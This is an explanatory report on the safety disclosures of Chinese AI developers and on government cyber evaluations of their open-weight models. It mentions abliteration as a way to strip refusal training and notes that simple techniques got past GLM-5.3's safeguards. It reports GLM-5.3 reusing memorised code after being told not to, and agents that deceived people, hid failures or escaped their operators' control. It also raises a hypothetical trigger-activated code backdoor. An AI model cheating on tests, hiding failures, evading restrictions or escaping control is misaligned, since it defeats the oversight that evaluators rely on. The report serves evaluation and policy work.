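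*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a report by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so the report suggests that both thought some of their models might be, although they may simply have been careful. In November, the American law firm Akin wrote in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that it was still unsettled which activities companies had to register.

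The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes to the list as a proposal.

Some companies have changed their releases without waiting for the final rules. Ding and Anderson reported in November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Alibaba had launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing its weights. Tencent removed some cyberattack functions from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

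Reducing these abilities probably makes the models safer to release, but it also makes foreign tests less informative. A tester in London who finds that Hy4 is poor at cyberattacks has measured the version that Tencent released, not the original model.

Foreign researchers could also lose access to technical reports. Besides weights, the draft covers a large model's source code, architecture and training methods. Papers already public would be exempt, but a developer might have to check whether publishing a new one counts as an export. Outsiders rely on such papers to estimate how much compute Chinese developers use, so even a few omitted details would make their estimates less certain.

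The draft could also weaken the European Commission's new power to demand a model's weights and source code for an evaluation. Alibaba could let the Commission test a restricted Qwen model through an API without an export licence, but sending the weights to Brussels would probably require one, in addition to any approval under Article 36.

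## What Chinese developers publish about their models

Foreign regulators could read Chinese developers' test results if the developers published them, but few do. In October 2026, the American research firm SemiAnalysis reported that it had found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Yet some of these companies publish far more about how they build their models than OpenAI or Anthropic does.

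### SemiAnalysis's count of safety results

SemiAnalysis reviewed models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis counted a disclosure only if the company had published a specific result for a named model, for example on harmful output, jailbreaking, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe.

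| What SemiAnalysis found | Models | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result tied to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Neither a result nor "no disclosure" | 13 | 1.5% |

The 13 models in the last row are the total minus the 31 and the 813. Reuters does not explain them. Their developers may have mentioned safety tests without giving results, which would be a disclosure, but not one that SemiAnalysis accepted.

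The Arabic news site Arab48 reports that the total consists of 741 models meant for products and 116 research models. It says the researchers searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for each one, and did not apply a flagship model's results to its other sizes and versions.

This last rule lowers the percentage. A company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes tests of the largest gets credit for one model out of eight, even if the smallest runs on a phone and can do little harm. Companies also differ in how they divide their models into versions, so SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these percentages.

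But small variants do not explain the whole result. *Why Chinese companies aren't investing in frontier AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) reviewed the latest technical blogs, reports or model cards from eight leading Chinese developers in May and found no safety results in any of them, though the newsletter lists documents from only seven companies. The sample was small, but the models were recent and prominent.

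The count also does not measure how much testing companies do in private, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. LeiTech, a Chinese technology site, argues that a lack of disclosure does not necessarily mean poor safety. It compares safety results with scores on a popular smartphone benchmark, which some manufacturers began optimising their phones for once high scores won praise. AI developers could do the same with published safety tests. That risk is a better argument for independent testing than for publishing nothing.

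The comparison with the United States is harder, because SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American developers. A count that included every small and experimental model from Google or Meta might also produce a low percentage. The most capable models offer a more informative comparison. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Leading American developers have published tests in these areas for some of their main models.

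### How DeepSeek scored on transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives a developer one point for each of 100 facts it discloses. For the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* assessed the R1 model. DeepSeek scored 32 points, which the table groups by subject.

| Subject | Points | What DeepSeek disclosed or left out |
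|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5 of 20 | Gave the amount of data but not its main sources |
| Computing power and training process | 6 of 14 | Gave chips, duration and training stages but not total operations |
| The model and access to it | 5 of 8 | Published the weights and architecture |
| Capability tests | 2 of 4 | Published scores but not the code to reproduce them |
| Risks and safeguards | 2 of 10 | Listed risks but gave no test results at release |
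| Release and distribution | 5 of 8 | Published a change log but no risk thresholds |
| Use, incidents and feedback | 0 of 19 | Gave no usage figures or policy on disclosing incidents |
| Model behaviour and safeguards for users | 3 of 9 | Let users read the model's reasoning |
| Usage rules and governance | 4 of 8 | Published usage rules but no whistleblower policy |

DeepSeek earned its two points on risk by listing the risks it considers and disclosing that it uses reinforcement learning to reduce them. The list includes hallucination, privacy, copyright, data security, harmful content and bias, but not biological weapons or loss of control. Stanford CRFM also found no information about outside evaluators or how DeepSeek protects unreleased weights from theft.

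The total is a rough measure. DeepSeek lost a point for publishing the hours its chips ran instead of the number of operations, although a reader can estimate the operations from the hours. It gained a point for announcing that "multimodal support" was coming. Disclosing the water used in training also counts for as much as disclosing the results of risk tests, so a regulator should look at the individual items before the total.

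In the same edition, Anthropic scored 46, OpenAI 35, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. DeepSeek and OpenAI had similar scores, but probably for different reasons. OpenAI keeps the weights and architecture of its main models secret but publishes detailed system cards.

#### The safety results in DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek published safety results for R1 with a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after the model's release. These results don't count in the index, which only gives credit for risk tests that a developer publishes at the time of release.

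Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure in DeepSeek's technical papers that puts the model's jailbreaking rate at up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek claimed that a "risk control system" had resolved the problem. Researchers at the China Media Project, which publishes Lingua Sinica, then tested DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably active. Within about five minutes, they still obtained instructions for making weapons and drugs.

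A company in Milan that runs R1 on its own servers would not have DeepSeek's risk control system, or any equivalent unless it built one. The published figures for the model without that system are therefore more useful to a foreign regulator than the figures with it, but developers have the most reason to leave such figures out.

### Safety grades for Chinese and American developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades companies on both their safety practices and what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, which used evidence up to 8 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C+ or a C, while the three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, received a D or D−. None of the three Chinese companies had a public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*.

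Two other American companies, Meta and xAI, also received Ds, so the index shows a gap between three American companies and everyone else it graded. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* similarly argues that, although Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, most of the difference disappears if OpenAI and Anthropic are left out.

The reviewers also thought that China's binding rules on content labels and incident reports, along with its voluntary national standards, gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability in some areas than Western companies had. But Chinese companies send those incident reports to Chinese authorities, so the reports are of little use to a regulator in Brussels or Canberra.

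### What technical reports and listing documents reveal

DeepSeek published a configuration file detailed enough for others to reproduce R1's architecture. Its technical reports describe each stage of training, including the chips and time used. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about 2.8 million chip-hours. Turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 more chip-hours, on 512 chips of the same type.

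The later training thus added only about 5 percent to the chip-hours, so an estimate of R1's compute that covers just pre-training is only slightly too low. OpenAI and Anthropic publish no comparable figures for their main models.

DeepSeek's cost estimate of $5.6 million for V3 is the number of chip-hours used in training multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It excludes staff, data and earlier experiments. A regulator who read it as the full cost of building a frontier model would greatly underestimate how much money and equipment a new competitor needs.

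A foreign tester may also see a Chinese company's best model sooner than an American company's. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai releases its models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months and very likely have much better models internally. If this is right, outsiders can learn more about Z.ai than about its American competitors by testing released models. But the estimate is an outsider's judgement, since none of these companies publishes a full list of its internal models.

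Chinese developers are free to stop publishing weights. Stanford HAI notes that Baidu did the opposite, releasing the weights of some flagship models after a period of keeping them closed. In the summer of 2026, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicted that Chinese companies would soon stop releasing the weights of their frontier models because the government would consider advanced cyber skills too dangerous. Alibaba's decision to withhold its flagship Qwen model in November fits that prediction, but one company's decision is limited evidence.

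#### Hong Kong listing documents

MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. A prospectus covers matters that technical reports rarely do, such as audited revenue, major shareholders and legal risks. The company and its directors can be liable for false statements in it. California's attorney general could use the revenue figures to check whether either company exceeds the $500 million threshold.

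A prospectus is less useful on safety, because it can mention a commitment without showing whether the company kept it. Inferential Gap notes that Zhipu, in its prospectus, highlighted being the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 summit in Seoul. According to an independent tracker that the newsletter cites, Zhipu had provided no evidence by the February 2025 deadline that it had carried out any of the five main parts of the commitments.

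### Z.ai delays the weights of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

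Moonshot AI also released the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after the hosted model, but Inferential Gap suggests the delay was meant to give the company's technical partners time to prepare.

Z.ai divided the release of GLM-5.3 into stages. Subscribers to its coding service could use the model from the start. Selected security partners would then test it in controlled settings before Z.ai opened the API to other customers and, last, released the weights.

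Z.ai runs one program on its servers to screen for harmful cyber activity and another to monitor the model's reasoning. Neither program comes with the downloadable weights, so Z.ai trained the model itself to refuse harmful requests while still helping with legitimate security work.

Users can undo that training with a technique called abliteration, which finds the internal patterns associated with refusals and suppresses them. It takes little computing power and no retraining. Inferential Gap therefore argues that developers should test how an open-weight model behaves after such changes. Z.ai did not say whether it would run these tests, but it admitted that no developer can control every later modification or use.

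#### What outsiders could check

| What Z.ai said | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 had the top score on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws | They could repeat the test on the hosted model, if its safeguards allowed it, or on the weights once available |
| The model had found nearly 2,500 flaws in real software | They could consult a public ledger showing whether Z.ai had disclosed each flaw |
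| Selected partners would test the model before the weights came out | Very little, because Z.ai did not name the partners |
| Safety training would reduce misuse of the weights | They could test this properly only with the weights, after which Z.ai could no longer recall them |

Z.ai also published results from two tests of how well the model exploits flaws. The model did much better than its predecessor, GLM-5.2, but was well behind Anthropic's Mythos. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) focused on the company's more favourable claim that the model beat Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark.

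Anthropic later ran its own test, which Willison (2026) quotes. On 100 tasks from an internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 percent of trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 percent, a difference too small to show reliably which model is better. GLM-5.2 never succeeded, which supports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 is a large improvement. However, Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and outsiders cannot rerun its private test.

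*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes GLM-5.3's improvement in cybersecurity entirely to fine-tuning GLM-5.2. A regulator relying on test results for GLM-5.2 would have missed the new ability. This is the best argument for SemiAnalysis's decision to count each version separately, even though it makes the overall percentage look worse.

#### Whether two weeks was enough

Inferential Gap welcomed the delay but criticised its fixed length, because Z.ai could not know in advance how long it would take to test the model and repair vulnerable software. It preferred the approach of the American company Thinking Machines Lab, which does not treat releasing the weights as an automatic last stage. Z.ai's announcement also did not specify which test result would have led the company to withhold the weights.

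In a count that ended a month after the announcement, SemiAnalysis found no Chinese frontier text model with published tests in all three areas of danger. This suggests that Z.ai had published cyber scores but still not results on both biological risks and loss of control.

### Why developers publish so few safety results

Chinese law does not require developers to publish tests for dangerous capabilities, but this can only be part of the explanation. American law did not require it either when OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, two and a half years before California passed SB 53.

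Inferential Gap argues that American companies also faced pressure from campaign groups, donors and safety-minded employees, who could make a poor record embarrassing and recruitment harder. Chinese companies have faced much less of this pressure. The D grades for Meta and xAI suggest that it does not work on every American company.

Chinese developers may also have written documents to comply with European law that SemiAnalysis could not see. In May 2026, Inferential Gap expected several Chinese companies to hurry to meet the EU's rules before enforcement began in August. If any did, they would have given their test results to the AI Office without having to publish them.

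#### Staff and computing power

DeepSeek's small staff might explain its record, but large companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance also publish very little.

Computing power is a more general constraint, because American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to chips and safety work can use a lot of them. According to Inferential Gap, OpenAI has devoted up to 16 percent of its computing power on some launches to a system that applies its safety policies. A company that is short of chips may prefer to use them to build a better model. But publishing tests that a company has already run takes almost no computing power, and DeepSeek has reportedly kept some of its tests private.

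#### Different views of risk

Chinese developers may also worry less about catastrophic risks. The newsletter Inferential Gap cites a survey in which 83 percent of people in China agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 42 percent in the United States. It also reports conversations with researchers at Chinese companies. Some said that catastrophes were far-fetched or that the government would step in if models became dangerous. Others thought that the people who deploy an open model were responsible for its misuse. The newsletter warns that these conversations may not be representative.

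DeepSeek's published list of risks fits this explanation, and Z.ai's recent behaviour suggests that views can change as models improve. On 11 July 2026, its co-founder Tang Jie told staff in a letter that the company planned to commit about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally. He wrote during a volatile period for the company's shares and was also justifying its plans to investors, so the letter is evidence only of what Z.ai intended to spend. The delay of GLM-5.3 a month later is stronger evidence of a change, because releasing models quickly is one of Z.ai's advantages over its American competitors.

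#### Commercial caution

Critics used DeepSeek's own jailbreaking figures against it, which gives other companies a reason to keep similar figures private. Publishing strong cyber scores, by contrast, can attract customers as well as warn the public. These incentives probably help explain why Z.ai published detailed scores for what GLM-5.3 could do but much less about how well its safeguards worked.

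China's proposed export controls could make companies more reluctant to publish even those scores. World-leading capability is one of the draft's tests for requiring a licence, so a company that advertised a record cyber score might help officials conclude that its model needs a licence. The draft cannot explain SemiAnalysis's result, because the count ended a month before the government published it.

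Commercial caution and a more relaxed view of risk seem to best explain what Chinese developers publish about their models. These explanations apply to both large and small companies, and to tests that companies have run and those they have not.

Some results may reach the public through a Chinese institute instead. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, released its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July 2026, and that it would then issue certificates and publicise the results. Foreign regulators could read whatever the institute published, but a company that expected a poor result might not register.

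## Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results on the model's cyberattack skills, its resistance to hijacking or the strength of its safeguards. CAISI (2026) finished measuring all three on 8 July, 22 days after the release. It needed nothing from Z.ai except the weights, which anyone could download.

### Testing with and without the weights

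CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on their own cloud servers, without sending any questions to Z.ai's service. They used the settings that Z.ai recommends and first repeated two of its published results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, to check their setup. Such details can affect scores. On the mathematics tests, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

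A government that tests this way doesn't need China's consent, because it takes no action on Chinese territory and asks nobody there for documents. It can also repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model and keep its test questions private.

Testing an open-weight model mainly requires hardware and people who can build good tests. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, has looked for contractors to run open-weight models for it, according to MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews*. Other governments can do the same. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own test of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026 and found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

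Testers lose most of these advantages if a model runs only on the developer's servers. They have to send their questions to the company, which could read them and train its next model on them. The company can also change the model or its filters between two tests, or close the testers' account. If a filter blocks a request, the testers cannot tell whether the model itself could have carried it out.

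American developers have let CAISI test the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the filters around the models switched off, an option ordinary customers don't have. CAISI's reports mention no similar arrangement with a Chinese company.

### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The first report, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack or prompt into giving harmful answers.

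Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking followed in November. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. It nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge, scoring 89.3 percent against 89.8, but fell well behind on a set of hacking exercises, scoring 40.0 against 73.5. CAISI also reported a result that a developer would be unlikely to publish itself. The model repeated about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent when asked in English.

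In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. On CAISI's tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own benchmark results made it look about as good as American models that were only two months old.

GLM-5.2 came closer to American models. CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and similar in cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In tests of safeguards, it resisted hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models but answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

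### How test scores become a lag in months

CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to convert results on hundreds of test questions into a number of months. Examiners use the method to compare students and exam questions on one scale, so that a student gets more credit for solving a question that most others failed. CAISI treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions.

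1. The testers give the models tasks from the same benchmarks, with similar software tools and limits on the amount of text they can process, and record which tasks each model solves.
2. A statistical program assigns an ability to every model and a difficulty to every task, choosing the values that best fit the pattern of successes and failures.
3. The testers plot each model's ability against its release date. They draw one straight line through the American models that set a new national record and another through the Chinese ones.
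4. They measure how many months separate the two lines at the same level of ability.

The program in the second step assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI publishes abilities on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro makes its odds of success about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

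CAISI's overall score, which gives five subjects equal weight, hides large differences between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent to GPT-5.5's 100 on one competition mathematics test, but 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a programming test. For a regulator concerned mainly with cyberattacks, the cyber results are more useful than the overall score.

The lag is also measured between public releases. If American companies hold finished models for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies release theirs within days, as Interconnects estimates Z.ai does, the gap between the companies' internal models is larger than the published lag.

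#### Why some tests stay secret

Developers train their models on text from the web, which can include public benchmark questions and their answers, so a model may score well from memory. CAISI therefore keeps its own benchmark, PortBench, off the internet, which testers call being "held out". PortBench asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language and then checks the result with hidden tests.

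DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 5 points below Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and 16 points below it on PortBench. The larger gap on PortBench is weak evidence that DeepSeek's model had memorised answers to the public problems. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as DeepSeek's model on both tests, so PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

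Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, found more direct evidence in GLM-5.3. When Irregular tested the model's ability to find flaws in open-source software, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. In another test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) treats this as cheating. A high score on that kind of test is also weak evidence of how the model would do on software it has never seen.

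### Kimi K3 before the release of its weights

Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the British and American governments published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can, meaning a program that takes advantage of the flaw. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing V8 to running arbitrary code, which allows an attacker to hijack the target.

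The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made several attempts and could process up to 100 million tokens in each.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
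| Flaws that let the model run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Shen (2026) reports the American average on ExploitBench in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and notes that the institutes did not name the models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* confirms that GLM-5.2 never reached the highest stage either.

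Kimi K3 was clearly weaker than the best American models. The size of its lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain, because CAISI itself had reported a score of only 21 percent for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench earlier that month, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven out of ten. From that one success, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a much harder target. But an attacker can usually try again, which makes one success in ten more worrying than it sounds. The model's safeguards did not stop any of these attempts.

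The institutes could not run their usual range of tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not describe. Their estimate of the model's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

Publishing before the weights came out gave companies a few days' warning, but neither government could delay the release. The warning was possible only because Moonshot AI had offered the model online first. Z.ai's decision in August to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, reported by Axios, gave outsiders a similar opportunity.

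Moonshot AI later published Kimi K3's weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. UK AISI had said it would then test the model in the same way as other open-weight models. It is unclear whether AISI has published the results.

### Lag estimates up to December 2026

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), published in July, gave the first public British estimate based on a full set of tests. It put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose weights are secret, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait, a senior official at the institute, had suggested a gap of five to seven months in June.

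The British institute tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, and on longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, it matched the best American models from four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", one of the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September and called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). They found that simple techniques often got past the model's safeguards. CAISI put GLM-5.3 around four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular's tests in October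 suggested a larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

Epoch AI also found a larger gap. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

| Tester | Chinese model | Subject | Estimated lag |
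|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects together | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All subjects together | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | About 5 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
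| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The two figures for GLM-5.2 from CAISI are the time between its release and that of the American model it most resembled.

#### Why the estimates differ

The American figure of eight months and the British figure of four to seven months differ largely because they cover different models and tasks. The American figure is for DeepSeek V4 Pro across five subjects, while the British figure is for cyber tasks only and includes the stronger GLM-5.2. Both governments found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, except that it struggled more with the British simulated network attack, which requires a model to keep to a plan for a long time. UK AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skills or because it lost track of the plan. It regards this result as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer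 simulated networks than short tasks.

The method of comparison adds some error. Strong American models come out every few months, so a Chinese model that falls just short of one is matched with the one before it, which adds the time between the two releases to its measured lag. The measured lag also depends on whether the American frontier includes models that only selected customers could use, such as Mythos Preview. CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4 Pro compared only publicly released models.

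The disagreement over GLM-5.3 is more serious because it concerns whether anyone can now download a model roughly as good at hacking as the ones that prompted government warnings in spring 2026. In April, those models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever measured. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so a lag of four months would put it roughly level with them, while a lag of six or seven months would put it level with weaker models. Anthropic's results support the shorter lag, with working attacks in 12 percent of GLM-5.3's attempts and 14 percent of Mythos's, according to The Straits Times. Irregular's results fit the longer lag better.

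None of these figures is a forecast, and UK AISI warned that its own could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat April's advances. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that tighter American controls on chips and on copying from American models could widen the gap to nine months. The size of the lead matters in arguments about slowing AI development, as Qian describes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, so a three-month difference between two estimates can matter a lot politically.

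### Objections to the tests

#### The choice of benchmarks

DeepSeek V4 Pro looked two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well. DeepSeek is not known to have made any such commitment. CAISI's commitment answers the possible criticism that it picked benchmarks by their results, but its list still reflects a judgement about which skills matter.

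A test that the Israeli company A Security published on 23 November shows how much depends on that judgement. The company built new web applications, so no model could have memorised the answers, and hid flaws in them. Each AI model then looked for the flaws as part of the company's own hacking system. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of them in every run and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent. Both matched or beat all five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

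This shows that "months behind" is too simple a description for a company that wants to know whether criminals could use a free Chinese model against its website. It doesn't refute the government results, because finding a planted flaw in a web application is a different skill from turning a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack. The test also included no Anthropic models, and each test environment had only 14 flaws, so finding one more or one fewer changes the score by 7 points.

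Some users of the Chinese models also think the government tests underrate them. Kimi K3 needs many tokens to work through a problem, so a fixed token limit may stop it before it finishes. UK AISI concedes that its set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its methods to each one. Equal limits make comparisons between models fair, but they may understate what a patient attacker could get out of a model, which matters more to security officials.

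#### An American judge of Chinese models

CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American companies. According to NIST, when the first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A reader in Indonesia or Brazil has reason to wonder whether an agency under him would publish a result that favoured a Chinese company.

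It has done so at least twice. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world.

The better protection against bias is that others can repeat much of the work. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and run ExploitBench on it, but outsiders cannot check the PortBench results, because that test must stay secret to be useful. The British results for GLM-5.2 offer some independent support. But Britain is a close ally and tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, so a similar result from a government with no stake in the competition would be more convincing.

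In the ability tests, CAISI switched off the outer filters around the American models, but every model, American or Chinese, kept the refusal training built into its weights, so the two groups were tested under roughly equal conditions. In the safeguard tests, the American models had their filters on, while the Chinese models had only the safeguards built into their weights. This matches how a bank would run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but CAISI acknowledges that tests of Z.ai's hosted service could have produced different results.

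### What testing from outside cannot show

Tests reveal very little about training data. When GLM-5.3 reproduces open-source code word for word, that code was almost certainly in its training data, but nobody can reconstruct the rest of the data from such fragments. Test scores also cannot establish whether a developer trained its model on the outputs of an American one. The House Homeland Security Committee claims that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted this way, while several Chinese companies deny it. The Decoder suggests that such copying may explain why Kimi K3 did badly at building exploits. Copying can apparently be used to explain both high and low scores, so regulators would need other evidence, such as the American companies' records of who used their models.

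A test of published weights also shows only the minimum capability of the developer's best model, because the company may have withheld a stronger version or, as Tencent did with Hy4, weakened the model before releasing it.

The same House committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. For example, a model could write sound code in every test and insert a weakness only when it finds a particular company's name in the files. Having the weights lets testers search for such behaviour more thoroughly, but they can still try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs.

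Incidents inside a company leave no trace in a model's weights. In September, Reuters counted at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models had deceived people, hidden failures or tried to get around restrictions. According to The Straits Times, Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operator's control, as agents at American companies had. This is only mildly reassuring, since several of the American escapes are known because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them, and Chinese companies publish no comparable reports.

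An outside tester also cannot find out what a developer knew. CAISI established how GLM-5.2 responds to requests for help with an attack, but not whether Z.ai had run similar tests before releasing the model, what it found, or who decided that the result was acceptable. A regulator would need Z.ai's records to judge whether the company acted responsibly.

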